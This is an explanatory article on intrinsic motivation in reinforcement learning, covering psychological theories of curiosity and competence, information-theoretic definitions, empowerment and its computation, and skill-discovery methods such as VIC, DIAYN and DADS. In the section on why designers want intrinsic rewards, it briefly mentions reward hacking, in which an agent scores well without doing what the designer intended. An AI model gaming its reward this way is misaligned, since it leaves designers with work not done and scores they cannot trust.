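# Empowerment and mutual-information skill rewards as a unified account of intrinsic motivation

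## Intrinsic motivation and the information theory behind it

Intrinsic motivation is the motivation to do something for its own sake, as when a child plays or an animal explores with nothing to gain. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, borrowed the term from psychology and applied it to artificial agents. They call a reward intrinsic when the agent computes it from its own interaction with the world, and external when it defines a task that someone has given the agent.

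Many intrinsic rewards come from information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty. Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's choices can determine what it later observes. Skill rewards are higher when an observer could tell from the outcome which of several learned behaviours the agent was using. Other rewards depend on how much the agent learns about its world, or on how well its past observations predict its future ones. The similarity of their formulas can make these rewards seem like versions of one quantity, and curiosity, skill learning and exploration seem like products of one drive. Psychologists looked for such a drive decades earlier but did not agree on what it was.

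### What the psychologists were trying to explain

In the 1940s most experimental psychologists explained behaviour by reinforcement. Clark Hull, the leading drive theorist, held that animals repeat whatever reduces a bodily drive, and that drives come from the needs for food, water, sex and the avoidance of pain. *A History of Human Motivation Theories* (Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci, 2019) describes results that did not fit this account. Rats would cross an electrified grid to reach an unfamiliar part of a maze, and rhesus monkeys would learn to solve problems when the only reward was a look around. In 1950 Harry Harlow, who watched monkeys keep working at puzzles without reinforcement, became the first scientist to use the term "intrinsic motivation".

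Drive theorists tried to fit exploration into their theory. Some suggested that novelty causes anxiety and that exploring relieves it, but frightened animals turned out to explore less. Others suggested that animals explore because exploring has led them to food in the past, yet animals explore soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn this. Finally, theorists proposed new drives to explore, to manipulate, and to avoid boredom. None of these came from a bodily deficit, which was what Hull had meant by a drive.

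Robert White proposed in 1959 to replace the list with a single psychological tendency, competence. He held that animals and people take satisfaction in producing effects and developing their capacities, and that curiosity and play are ways of doing so. White called this effectance motivation, and it was already a unified account because it treated curiosity as part of competence.

*Curiosidad y exploracion* (Berlyne, 1970), the Spanish translation of a 1966 article by Daniel Berlyne, defines curiosity as the discomfort of lacking information, which leads an animal to look for the particular thing it does not know. Berlyne distinguished this from the exploration of a bored animal, which will take the right amount of stimulation from any source. Both depend on what he called collative properties, such as novelty, surprise and complexity, so named because an animal has to collate, or compare,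 several stimuli to detect them.

Two of Berlyne's experiments connect curiosity to information theory fairly directly. People read literary quotations, each with two or three possible authors, and saw how many schoolteachers out of a hundred had supposedly chosen each name. They were more curious when there were three candidates rather than two, and when the teachers' choices were more evenly split. More alternatives and more even odds both raise entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty.

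But more novelty did not always attract more interest. Rats injected with salt water pressed a bar an average of 11.7 times in a fifteen-minute session when pressing it produced a novel change of light, and 4.8 times when the change was familiar. Rats on methamphetamine showed the reverse preference, averaging 3.9 presses for the novel change and 9.0 for the familiar one. Berlyne argued that a stimulus is most rewarding when it raises arousal moderately, and that the drugged rats were already highly aroused.

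Edward Deci and Richard Ryan studied White's side of the subject in people. *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations* (Ryan and Deci, 2000) defines intrinsic motivation as doing an activity "for its inherent satisfactions rather than for some separable consequence". In the usual laboratory measure, the experimenter tells participants that their work on a task is over, leaves them alone with the task and some distractions, and times how long they go back to it. Participants who expected a tangible reward for performance spend less time on it afterward, which suggests that intrinsic and external motives may not simply add together.

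Ryan and Deci explain such results by three psychological needs: competence, autonomy and relatedness (a sense of belonging). According to their *Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation from a self-determination theory perspective* (2020), people with only one course of action open to them can still feel autonomous if they accept its value, and a choice among unwanted options may not increase autonomy. A formula that counts what an agent could bring about, such as empowerment, therefore measures something other than autonomy in this sense.

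### Why builders of learning agents wanted a formula

Take a robot in a corridor of five cells, with a charger in cell 5. The robot is the *agent*. The cell it stands in is the *state*, and its *actions* are to step left or right. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state: "always step right" is one policy, and tossing a coin in every cell is another. The designer supplies the *reward*, say 1 for the step onto the charger, where the run ends, and 0 for every other step. *Discounting* makes later rewards count for less. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, a reward loses a tenth of its value for each step of delay, so "always step right" is worth 1 from cell 4 and $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$ from cell 1. In the general form that Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give, the agent looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

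$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

the expected discounted sum of the rewards $R$ for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$.

A robot that moves by coin toss learns nothing from this reward until it reaches the charger by chance, which happens soon in five cells but might never happen in a large building. The designer can write a more generous reward by hand, but this takes expertise, and Yu and colleagues warn that a badly made one can lead to reward hacking, in which the agent scores well without doing what the designer wanted. An intrinsic reward gives the agent something to learn from in the meantime. *Intrinsic Rewards for Maintenance, Approach, Avoidance, and Achievement Goal Types* stresses that it may also lead the agent to acquire skills that have no immediate use but turn out to be useful later.

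Psychologists' accounts were of limited help because "inherent satisfaction" does not specify anything a programmer can compute. In *What is intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007) argued that the psychological theories are not operational, and sometimes not consistent, when read as designs for a reinforcement learner. In a follow-up, *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, they instead took a definition from Berlyne, under which an activity is intrinsically motivating if its interest depends mainly on comparing information from different stimuli, whatever those stimuli mean.

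A robot that looks for surprising readings on any of its sensors meets this definition, but one that looks for a high reading on its battery gauge does not, even though the battery is inside it. An internal motive can still be extrinsic, as when a child does homework in the hope of getting a dream job. The survey *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* repeats this definition as the more rigorous one.

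### Drives for knowledge and drives for competence

Oudeyer and Kaplan sort the possible rewards mainly into two classes, which correspond roughly to curiosity and skill. *Knowledge-based* rewards compare what the agent expected with what happened. The simplest is proportional to the prediction error,

$$r = C\,\lVert \tilde e - e\rVert,$$

where $\tilde e$ is the event the agent predicted, $e$ the event it observed and $C$ a constant. Other versions reward a fall in the error, so that the agent gains by learning and not merely by being wrong.

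*Competence-based* rewards start from a goal $g$ that the agent sets itself. The agent tries to reach it and ends up at $\tilde g$, and the distance $\lVert \tilde g - g\rVert$ measures how badly it failed. A designer can reward the choice of goals at which the agent fails most, or of goals at which it is improving fastest. Oudeyer and Kaplan think the reward for improvement closer to what the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi called flow, the absorption people feel in tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard. (They also describe a minor class of "morphological" rewards, for relations among signals that arrive at the same moment, such as several sensors changing in step.)

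Knowledge and competence can each exist without the other. If the corridor lights flicker in a regular pattern, the robot could learn to predict them perfectly but have no way to change them. It could also learn to reach the charger by trial and error without ever forming a prediction. Oudeyer and Kaplan write more generally that the ability to predict a situation is sometimes "only loosely coupled" to the ability to change it.

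Empowerment is hard to classify as either a knowledge-based or a competence-based reward. Oudeyer and Kaplan group it with the knowledge-based rewards, next to information gain, because its formula uses probability distributions over what the agent will perceive. But the terms in a reward's formula do not settle which drive it represents. Empowerment measures the agent's influence over the world, which is much closer to what White meant by competence, and Yu and colleagues present it as the idea behind methods for learning skills.

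### Measuring uncertainty and influence in bits

*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) gives most of the definitions the field relies on. Logarithms are base 2, so every quantity below is in bits.

*Entropy* is the uncertainty about a variable $Y$:

$$H(Y)=-\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y).$$

A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, and ten equally likely outcomes have 3.32 bits. In Berlyne's quotation experiments, the entropy would be 1 bit if the teachers split evenly between two authors, 1.58 bits if they split evenly among three, and 0.47 bits if they split 90–10 between two. *Conditional entropy*, $H(Y\mid X)$, is the average uncertainty about $Y$ that remains after learning $X$.

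*Mutual information* is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X).$$

Suppose the robot chooses left or right by flipping a fair coin, and its wheels slip so that one time in ten it moves the wrong way. The move has 1 bit of entropy before the choice is known and 0.47 bits once the choice is known, so the mutual information between choice and move is 0.53 bits.

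*Conditional mutual information*, $I(X;Y\mid Z)=H(Y\mid Z)-H(Y\mid X,Z)$, is how much learning $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$, on average, for someone who already knows a third variable $Z$. For example, suppose "switch up" means the lamp is on in half the rooms of a building and off in the other half. If the robot sets the switch by a coin toss, the switch position gives an observer 1 bit of information about the lamp if the observer knows which room it is, and 0 bits otherwise.

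*KL divergence* measures how far a distribution $P$ is from another distribution $Q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Its value depends on their order: it is 0.53 bits from a 90–10 coin to a fair one, and 0.74 bits from the fair coin to the 90–10 one. The figure for the slipping robot is also 0.53 bits, because mutual information is itself a KL divergence, between the joint distribution of two variables and the distribution they would have if they were independent.

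*Channel capacity* is the largest mutual information between an input and an output over all ways of choosing the input:

$$C=\max_{p(x)} I(X;Y).$$

When the robot is in the corner of a square grid, two of its four moves (up, down, left and right) run into a wall and leave it where it is. If it picks all four moves equally often, its move and its next position share 1.5 bits of information. If it instead makes the three possible positions equally likely, they share 1.58 bits, which is the capacity. In the middle of the grid, the four moves lead to four different cells, and the capacity is 2 bits. Empowerment is a capacity of this kind, so it depends on where the agent is, not on what it does there.

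### Three things "unified" could mean

The weakest claim is that a single notation, built from entropy, mutual information and related quantities, can express all the drives. Berlyne already said this of the collative properties. An intrinsic drive that could not be written this way would refute the claim, and relatedness looks like a candidate, since none of the quantities above represents belonging. Anyone who accepts Oudeyer and Kaplan's definition can reply that relatedness is not intrinsic motivation in their sense, but then the claim is true partly by definition. Prediction error is a distance rather than a number of bits, but it fits if the designer assumes Gaussian errors with fixed variance, because the squared distance is then a negative log-probability up to constants.

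Shared notation also implies very little about behaviour. In Belikov's example, an agent that always turns left in one room and right in another has high mutual information between its action and its current state, because the turn reveals the room. But the agent always takes the same action in a given room, so the mutual information between its action and its next state, given its current state, is zero. An agent rewarded for the first quantity would behave quite unlike an agent rewarded for the second, even though the two are written with nearly the same symbols.

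A stronger claim is that the drives are all the same objective with different settings. The settings might be which variables go into the mutual information, how many steps ahead they lie, what the agent already knows, and whether it maximises over its possible behaviours or takes its present behaviour as given. If this is true, the drives can be written in a common notation, but a common notation does not establish the claim, because unrelated formulas can share symbols. A drive that no setting reproduces would refute the claim. The objective must also be a single quantity, without a separate term for each drive. Otherwise a weighted sum of every known reward would count as a unification, because setting all but one of the weights to zero recovers each reward.

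Even if intrinsic rewards form a real family, that alone doesn't determine what an agent will do. Oudeyer and Kaplan classify two opposite rewards as intrinsic: one grows with prediction error, and the other shrinks with it and so favors the familiar. A single objective with an adjustable exponent covers both, so it would fit an agent that seeks surprise or one that avoids it, depending on the exponent.

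The strongest claim is that an agent maximising one objective, with its settings fixed in advance, will be curious, acquire skills and explore. It is strongest in the sense that it rules out far more than the other claims. It could be true even if the usual curiosity formula were not a member of the family, since an agent might explore for some other reason. A single environment in which the agent reliably neglects one of these behaviours is enough to refute the claim for a given objective.

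Several cases may be such failures. Once the robot has learned the layout of the grid, it has nothing left to discover, so a reward for learning is zero in every cell. The one-step capacity is still 2 bits in the middle and 1.58 bits in the corner, so a reward for capacity still favours the middle. Belikov notes that an agent rewarded for the influence of its actions may stay in a small area with many reachable states and switch among them, and suggests that more capable systems may need several complementary objectives. Berlyne's rats present a similar problem in animals, because a fixed taste for novelty doesn't explain why a drug should reverse their preference. A defender can always respond to a counterexample by lengthening the horizon or adding arousal to the variables, but if each environment needs its own adjustment, only the claim about a family still holds.

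## Empowerment as the capacity to influence the future

Empowerment began as a proposal for unifying drives. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) looked for a single measure of how good a situation is for any animal or robot, so that designers would not have to write a new one for each task. They noted that chimpanzees seek status, people seek money, and good players of the board game Othello seek mobility, meaning the number of moves open to them. All three are useful for many purposes, so they are worth having even before one has a specific use for them. Klyubin and colleagues proposed that their common feature is influence over what the agent will later perceive.

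### The definition

Suppose a robot in state $s$ takes $n$ actions, $A_1,\dots,A_n$, and $S_n$ is what its sensors read after the last one. The number $n$ is the horizon. The robot's $n$-step empowerment is

$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s)=\max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\,S_n\mid s).$$

A robot's empowerment is the capacity of a channel that has action sequences as its input and sensor readings as its output. The world determines how likely each reading is after each sequence, so the capacity is the highest mutual information between sequences and readings that the robot could achieve by varying how often it chooses each sequence. If the robot has a hundred actions and they all lead to the same reading, its empowerment is 0 bits. If it can reliably produce either of two readings, its empowerment is 1 bit.

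Mutual information alone does not show influence. A robot that puts up an umbrella whenever it sees clouds creates a correlation between umbrellas and rain, but doesn't cause the rain. The definition avoids this by assuming that the robot picks its actions independently of everything else, as an experimenter would, so any connection between action and reading must come from the action.

The maximising distribution only gives the state a score and does not describe what the agent does. Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, distinguish the probing sequences, which the agent considers but never carries out, from the action it takes. To choose that action, the agent predicts the state each available action would lead to, computes the empowerment of each state, and moves to the one with the highest score. Once it reaches the best state in its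 surroundings, it may stay there without using any of the options that gave the state its score. Skill rewards depend on a separate quantity, effective empowerment, which is the information that an agent's own repertoire of behaviours achieves.

Unlike most curiosity rewards, empowerment therefore evaluates an agent's current state. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, contrast it with rewards for learning, which depend on the path the agent has taken and what it found there.

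### A grid and a noisy choice

Put the robot on a 5×5 grid with five actions: a step in each of the four directions, and "stay". A step into a wall leaves it where it is, its sensors report its position, and nothing happens at random. The action sequence then determines the final cell, so $H(S_n\mid A_1,\dots,A_n)=0$ and the mutual information is just the entropy of the final cell. That entropy is highest when every reachable cell is equally likely. In a deterministic world, then,

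$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s)=\log_2(\text{number of different readings the robot can bring about}).$$

From the centre, two actions can take the robot to any of 13 cells: the centre itself, its four neighbours and the eight cells two steps away. Its two-step empowerment is therefore $\log_2 13=3.70$ bits. From a corner it can reach only 6 cells, so its empowerment is $\log_2 6=2.58$ bits. Along a shortest route from the corner to the centre that passes through the cell diagonally next to the corner, the number of reachable cells rises from 6 to 8, 11, 12 and then 13. The robot can therefore find the centre by comparing the empowerment of neighbouring cells.

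As with single moves in the corner, choosing among all 25 two-step sequences equally often would give less than the capacity, with 3.54 bits at the centre and 2.11 bits in the corner. The gap can be much wider. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2011) gives an example in which an agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last to another. Choosing the actions equally often gives only 0.08 bits, but the capacity is 1 bit because the agent can choose between two states.

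Noise can reduce empowerment. When slipping wheels in the corridor flip the result of one choice in ten, the robot's empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0.53 bits. (Using both actions equally often is optimal here, because the noise affects them equally.) Since $2^{0.53}\approx1.44$, the robot has the equivalent of about 1.44 reliable options. But if the result were flipped every time, empowerment would return to 1 bit, because a robot with reversed controls can still produce either result.

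### Computing it, and why long horizons are expensive

When outcomes are random, there is usually no simple formula for the best distribution over action sequences. The standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm (1972), which requires a list of every action sequence $a$ and the probability $p(s'\mid a)$ of each final reading $s'$.

1. Give every sequence the same probability, $p_0(a)$. Other starting values work too, provided none is zero, because the algorithm cannot revive a sequence whose probability is zero.
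2. Work out how likely each reading is overall, $p_k(s')=\sum_a p_k(a)\,p(s'\mid a)$.
3. For each sequence, compute the KL divergence $d_k(a)$ from its own distribution of readings, $p(s'\mid a)$, to the overall one, $p_k(s')$. This is large when the sequence leads to readings that the others rarely produce.
4. Multiply each sequence's probability by $2^{d_k(a)}$, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1.
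5. Repeat from step 2 until the estimate of empowerment, $\sum_a p_k(a)\,d_k(a)$, stops changing.

For a single step from the corner of the grid, three of the five actions leave the robot where it is ("stay" and the two steps into walls), and the other two lead to different neighbours. If all five actions are equally likely, the robot stays in the corner with probability 3/5. The divergence is $\log_2(5/3)=0.74$ bits for each of the three redundant actions and $\log_2 5=2.32$ bits for each of the other two, so the first estimate is 1.37 bits. Step 4 changes the probabilities to 1/9 for each redundant action and 1/3 for each of the others. All three cells are now equally likely, and the estimate is $\log_2 3=1.58$ bits, the correct value. One round is always enough in a deterministic world, but a noisy world generally requires more.

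Empowerment gets harder to compute as action sequences get longer, because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially. With five actions there are 25 sequences of two steps, 3,125 of five steps and nearly 10 million of ten. Jung and colleagues use a version for continuous states that compares every sequence with every other on randomly sampled outcomes, so the work in each round grows with the square of the number of sequences. Ten steps would require about 95 trillion comparisons for each sampled outcome, and the agent has to repeat the calculation for every state it might move to.

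Several methods reduce the computation needed. In a deterministic grid, a program can merge sequences that reach the same cell at the same time, and count cells instead. For an agent in a three-dimensional world of blocks, Salge and colleagues tried only a random sample of sequences, which is much faster but can miss outcomes that few sequences reach. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) reviews another method, which keeps the few short sequences that contribute most to empowerment and extends only those.

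When actions and sensors are continuous, empowerment can be infinite. A robot that could set a dial to any real number and read it back perfectly could send itself unlimited information. Real sensors are noisy, but in a noiseless simulation the designer has to choose a noise level, and the resulting empowerment value depends on that choice.

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) describes an approximation that avoids listing action sequences. It treats actions as small pushes on a system that would otherwise move by itself, and assumes that the final state responds to them linearly. It also adds Gaussian noise to the sensors and limits the total strength of the actions. Water-filling, a standard method, then finds the capacity by putting more of that strength into the pushes with the clearest effect on the sensors. The approximation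 works well for smooth motion but can miss an option that appears only after a large push, such as one that opens a door.

### Sensors, knowledge and horizon

Klyubin and colleagues showed how much the sensors matter by placing a box on an unbounded grid. Without a box, an agent can reach 61 cells in five steps, so its five-step empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere. An immovable box blocks some paths and lowers empowerment nearby, to as little as 5.86 bits. A box that the agent can push and see raises it to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can now bring about about 221 combinations of its own position and the box's. If the agent can push the box but not see it, empowerment is again 5.93 bits everywhere, so the agent has no reason to go near the box.

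Empowerment therefore measures only the influence that the agent can perceive. This also lets the designer steer behaviour without writing a reward. Salge and colleagues suggest in their review that a designer who wants an agent to concentrate on moving around can compute empowerment from a location sensor alone. Shah and colleagues' formula includes a matrix that selects which parts of the future state count. Empowerment is task-independent, as its users say, in the sense that nobody has to specify a goal, but the choice of sensors can influence behaviour in some of the ways a goal would.

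Empowerment also depends on what the agent knows. In the building where the light switches work in opposite ways in different rooms, an agent has 1 bit of empowerment over the lamp if it knows which room it is in, and 0 bits if it doesn't. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) call this knowledge a context and prove that taking it into account never lowers average empowerment.

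The horizon is the number of steps ahead over which empowerment is measured. With a horizon of one step, an agent in a tiny room can score the same as one in an open field. In a 10×10 maze, Klyubin and colleagues found that one-step empowerment ranged from 1 to 2.32 bits and depended mostly on adjacent walls. Ten-step empowerment ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits and tended to be higher in cells with a shorter average distance to the rest of the maze. An agent can therefore roughly estimate how central its position is without examining the whole maze. This pattern may not hold in other environments, because empowerment doesn't reflect anything beyond the horizon.

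Too long a horizon is also a problem. In eight steps the robot can get from any cell of the 5×5 grid to any other, so every cell scores $\log_2 25=4.64$ bits and the robot has no reason to prefer one to another. Extremely detailed sensors can have the same effect. If the robot's reading included a record of all its past actions, every sequence would produce a different reading and every state would again get the same score. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because empowerment cannot guide an agent that can do and perceive everything.

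### Acting blind and reacting to events

In the original definition, the agent commits to a whole sequence of actions before taking the first one, which engineers call open loop. This makes no difference in a deterministic world, where the agent can work out in advance everything it will see, but it can understate the agent's control in a random world.

Suppose a robot controls a lamp with two buttons, and a coin toss decides which button turns it on and which turns it off. If the robot must choose a button before the toss, the lamp comes on half the time whatever the robot does, so its empowerment is 0 bits. If it sees the toss first, it can choose whether the lamp is on or off, so its empowerment is 1 bit. The second case is closed loop, because the robot's actions respond to what it observes.

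Tiomkin and colleagues replaced the fixed sequences with policies $\pi$ that respond to everything the agent has observed and done so far. They define process empowerment as

$$\mathfrak{E}^{\mathrm{PR}}_n(s)=\max_{\pi} I(A_1,\dots,A_n,S_1,\dots,S_{n-1};\,S_n\mid s),$$

and compute it with a modified Blahut–Arimoto algorithm that updates the policy for each time step. Their main example is a windy bridge, three cells long, that leads from a cramped area to an open one. Wind sometimes moves the agent to a random neighbouring cell, and if the agent falls off the bridge it can do nothing more. Most fixed sequences end in a fall, so open-loop empowerment drops towards the middle of the bridge. An agent that always moves to a higher score therefore never crosses. Process empowerment rises steadily along the bridge, because it allows for an agent that corrects its course after each gust.

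But process empowerment also counts how well earlier observations predict later ones, even when the agent controls neither. Suppose a coin toss turns a lamp on or off at the first step, and the lamp then stays that way. A robot that can only watch the lamp has no influence over it, yet its process empowerment is 1 bit, because its first reading predicts its second. Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that their formula includes the influence of observed states, and say that a version without it would not immediately allow the same kind of algorithm. In their experiments, the gap between process and open-loop empowerment widened as noise increased. Some of that gap comes from the formula itself, since adding observations to it can never lower the mutual information.

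Another of their experiments is better evidence for the value of feedback because it measured where the agent went. A preset policy moved an agent down a hallway with a horseshoe-shaped obstacle in the middle, but the agent sometimes acted on empowerment instead. Either kind of empowerment guided it around the obstacle when there was no noise, but only process empowerment did so when a fifth of its moves were random.

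Directed information, introduced by James Massey in 1990, handles the lamp example better. It measures how much each action helps predict the next observation, beyond what earlier observations already reveal. It is 1 bit for the robot that sees the toss before pressing a button and 0 bits for the robot that only watches. Abel et al. (2025) generalise Massey's measure in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* and use it to define empowerment. They reverse the direction of influence to define an agent's plasticity, which is how much its observations shape its actions. They also prove that there is a tension between empowerment and plasticity.

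### Balancing without being told to

Klyubin and colleagues applied empowerment in 2008 to a standard control problem, a pole hinged to a moving cart, without specifying that the pole should stay up. Jung and colleagues extended the approach to harder problems in simulation. In one, a pendulum's motor was too weak to lift it in a single swing. The agent considered 125 three-step action sequences at a time and always moved towards higher empowerment. It swung the pendulum back and forth until it was upright, then kept it there. Jung and colleagues also computed the optimal behaviour for the explicit goal of getting the pendulum upright quickly, and it was almost identical to the agent's.

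The same method kept a simulated bicycle upright for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting positions, and many of its failures began in positions from which no rider could have recovered. A fallen bicycle had zero empowerment because the agent could no longer influence anything. The method also got an acrobot, a two-link arm with a motor only at the middle joint, to swing up into a handstand and balance there. One of the agent's three actions was a ready-made controller for balancing in a handstand, which makes this result less impressive, but empowerment still had to bring the arm to the position where that controller worked.

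In these experiments the agent knew in advance how its actions affected the system. Jung and colleagues then had an agent learn this for the pendulum as it acted. It reached steady performance in 3 episodes, whereas RMAX, a reinforcement learning algorithm with an explicit goal, took between 23 and 165, depending on how finely it divided the possible states. The empowerment agent's final behaviour was somewhat worse by the measure RMAX was optimising, with a cost of about 78 per episode against roughly 56 for RMAX. The comparison does not isolate the effect of empowerment, because RMAX had to learn the costs as well as the dynamics, and it treated each cell of its grid separately, while the empowerment agent used a statistical model that generalised between similar states.

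The learning agent's curiosity came from an adjustment separate from empowerment, which matters for the idea of a single drive. Jung and colleagues raised the score of any action whose result the agent could not yet predict well, up to the highest value that empowerment could take. Salge and colleagues state in their review that empowerment is not designed for exploration and is better seen as a complement to curiosity. An agent that already has high empowerment in a world it barely knows has no reason to investigate further.

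### The hypothesis that empowerment helps with many goals

In their review, Salge and colleagues propose that maximising empowerment produces behaviour that is useful for a range of goals, even though the agent pursues none of them. They call this the AI Empowerment Hypothesis. Two companion hypotheses concern biology: that organisms without a specific goal behave as if they were maximising empowerment, and that evolution tends to increase it. Their argument starts from preparedness, since most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even when they have no bottle to open and don't know when they might need one.

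The grid shows why this could work. If the robot is sent to a random cell, it travels an average of 2.4 steps from the centre and 4 from a corner. Jung and colleagues give the example of a goalkeeper who waits in the middle of the goal before a penalty kick, not knowing which way the ball will go.

The advantage depends on which goals are likely. If the charger is always in the corner, the centre is a poor place to wait, and a robot that only maximises two-step empowerment will never go to the charger. Salge and colleagues accept that an agent that maximises empowerment will not seek out a goal state where empowerment is low. Jung and colleagues note that their method would not hold a pendulum at an arbitrary slanted angle, which they consider an unnatural task. They describe the tasks in their experiments as survival problems, in which the agent must avoid states where it can no longer do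 anything. Success at these tasks is weak evidence about how the method would handle goals that require an agent to give up options.

The hypothesis is also hard to refute, because "a range of goals" could mean almost any range. Salge and colleagues concede that their hypotheses may be too general to test until they are applied to a particular scenario. A proper test would fix the environment, sensors, horizon and set of possible goals in advance, then compare an agent that had been maximising empowerment with one that had not. Experiments that combine empowerment with external tasks come closer to such a test.

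## Rewards for distinguishable skills and how they relate to empowerment

The agents that balanced pendulums and bicycles moved to states with many options, but their objective did not require them to use those options. Skill rewards do, because they reward the agent for behaving in ways that an observer could tell apart. Researchers have applied this approach to simulated humanoids that see only camera images, where listing action sequences would be infeasible. Some of them describe the result as empowerment. Skill rewards and empowerment are closely related, but an agent that maximises one can end up in very different states from an agent that maximises the other.

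### From mutual information to a reward

A skill is a policy with an extra input, the code $z$. At the start of each run the agent draws $z$ from a distribution $p(z)$, say one of four codes with equal probability, and keeps it until the run ends. The policy $\pi(a\mid s,z)$ gives the probability of each action in state $s$ under that code. Before training, the code makes no real difference to what the agent does. For it to matter, the states $S$ that the agent visits must carry information about it:

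$$I(S;Z)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid S)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 p(z\mid s)-\log_2 p(z)\right].$$

Here $p(z\mid s)$ is the probability that the agent is using skill $z$, given that it is in state $s$. Computing it exactly would require knowing how often every skill visits every state, which changes whenever the policy changes. Designers therefore train a classifier $q(z\mid s)$, usually a neural network, to guess the skill from the state. Putting the classifier's guess in place of the true probability gives a lower bound:

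$$I(S;Z)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 q(z\mid s)-\log_2 p(z)\right].$$

The gap between the two sides is the KL divergence from $p(z\mid s)$ to $q(z\mid s)$, averaged over the states the agent visits. A KL divergence is never negative, so a poor classifier makes the estimate too low and a perfect one makes it exact. The quantity inside the brackets is the skill reward,

$$r=\log_2 q(z\mid s)-\log_2 p(z).$$

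Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, pay the agent this reward at every step (they use natural logarithms, which only changes the units). Their method, DIAYN, repeats three steps:

1. Draw a skill at random and let the agent act on it.
2. Train the classifier to identify the skill from the states the agent visited.
3. Train the policy, by ordinary reinforcement learning, to earn more of the reward.

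The classifier and the policy maximize the same objective, so Eysenbach and colleagues describe training as a cooperative game. They contrast this with adversarial methods, which train two networks on opposing objectives and are often unstable.

For example, an agent might have four equally likely skills, so that $-\log_2 p(z)=2$, and a classifier that uses only where each one ends. If they all end in different places, the best classifier gives the correct skill a probability of 1, so $\log_2 q$ is 0 and the reward is 2 bits. If the third and fourth skills both end at the charger, the best classifier gives each a probability of 1/2 there, so those two skills earn $-1+2=1$ bit. The other two still earn 2 bits, and the average is 1.5 bits. If all four end in the same place, the best classifier gives each a probability of 1/4, and the reward is $-2+2=0$.

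The robot with two skills that end at the charger can reach three places. If it used each of the duplicate skills half as often as the others, its skills would convey $\log_2 3=1.58$ bits. The same shortfall appeared in the corner of the grid. To remove the shortfall, the agent has to learn $p(z)$ as well as the skills.

### Which outcome has to reveal the skill

*Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) lets the agent learn how often to use each skill. It calls skills options, and each option runs until the policy chooses to stop. The classifier in its method, VIC, identifies each option from where it began and where it ended, so two routes to the same place count as one option. The reward arrives once, at the end. An option can also react to disturbances on the way, unlike the fixed action sequences in the original definition of empowerment. In a 25×25 grid of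 four rooms, with a random push after every step, agents with reactive options could reliably reach the equivalent of 45.9 different states, compared with 4.7 for agents that committed to their actions in advance.

The first version of VIC worked in small grids but was hard to train with neural networks, because the reward kept changing as the classifier learned. The four-room result comes from a second version, which has no option codes. Its classifier infers each action from the final observation. In a 6×6 grid, an agent using this second version learned to push three blocks and could produce roughly 1,200 distinguishable arrangements of itself and the blocks.

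DIAYN shows the classifier every state along the way, so the policy gets feedback much more often. It also keeps $p(z)$ fixed and uniform. Eysenbach and colleagues found that VIC's learned distribution favours whichever skills are already distinct, so the agent practises only those and soon uses just a handful of them. But *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022) points out that with a fixed distribution, the agent no longer learns which skill suits which state, so it has no sensible way to chain skills together.

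Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*, looked at single transitions. Their method, DADS, maximises

$$I(S';Z\mid S)=H(S'\mid S)-H(S'\mid S,Z),$$

where $S'$ is the state after $S$. The first term is large when the skills together produce varied transitions, and the second is small when each skill's own transitions are predictable. DADS estimates the information in the opposite direction from DIAYN. Instead of guessing the skill, a model $q(s'\mid s,z)$ predicts the next state, and the reward is

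$$\log_2\frac{q(s'\mid s,z)}{\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}q(s'\mid s,z_i)},$$

where $z_1,\dots,z_L$ are randomly drawn skills. The agent does well when its actual skill explains what happened better than a random one would. The model is useful afterwards too, because a planner can use it to predict where each skill leads and so combine skills for a new task without more training.

Two later methods use pairs of consecutive states. They are METRA, which Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, introduced, and contrastive successor features (CSF), from Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), in *Can a MISL Fly?*

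| Method | What an observer sees | Information about the skill |
|---|---|---|
| VIC | the state where the skill ends, and where it began | $I(Z;S_T\mid s_0)$ |
| DIAYN | any single state along the way | $I(Z;S)$ |
| DADS | the next state, when the current one is already known | $I(Z;S'\mid S)$ |
| METRA and CSF | two consecutive states | $I(Z;S,S')$, with changes that are in dispute |

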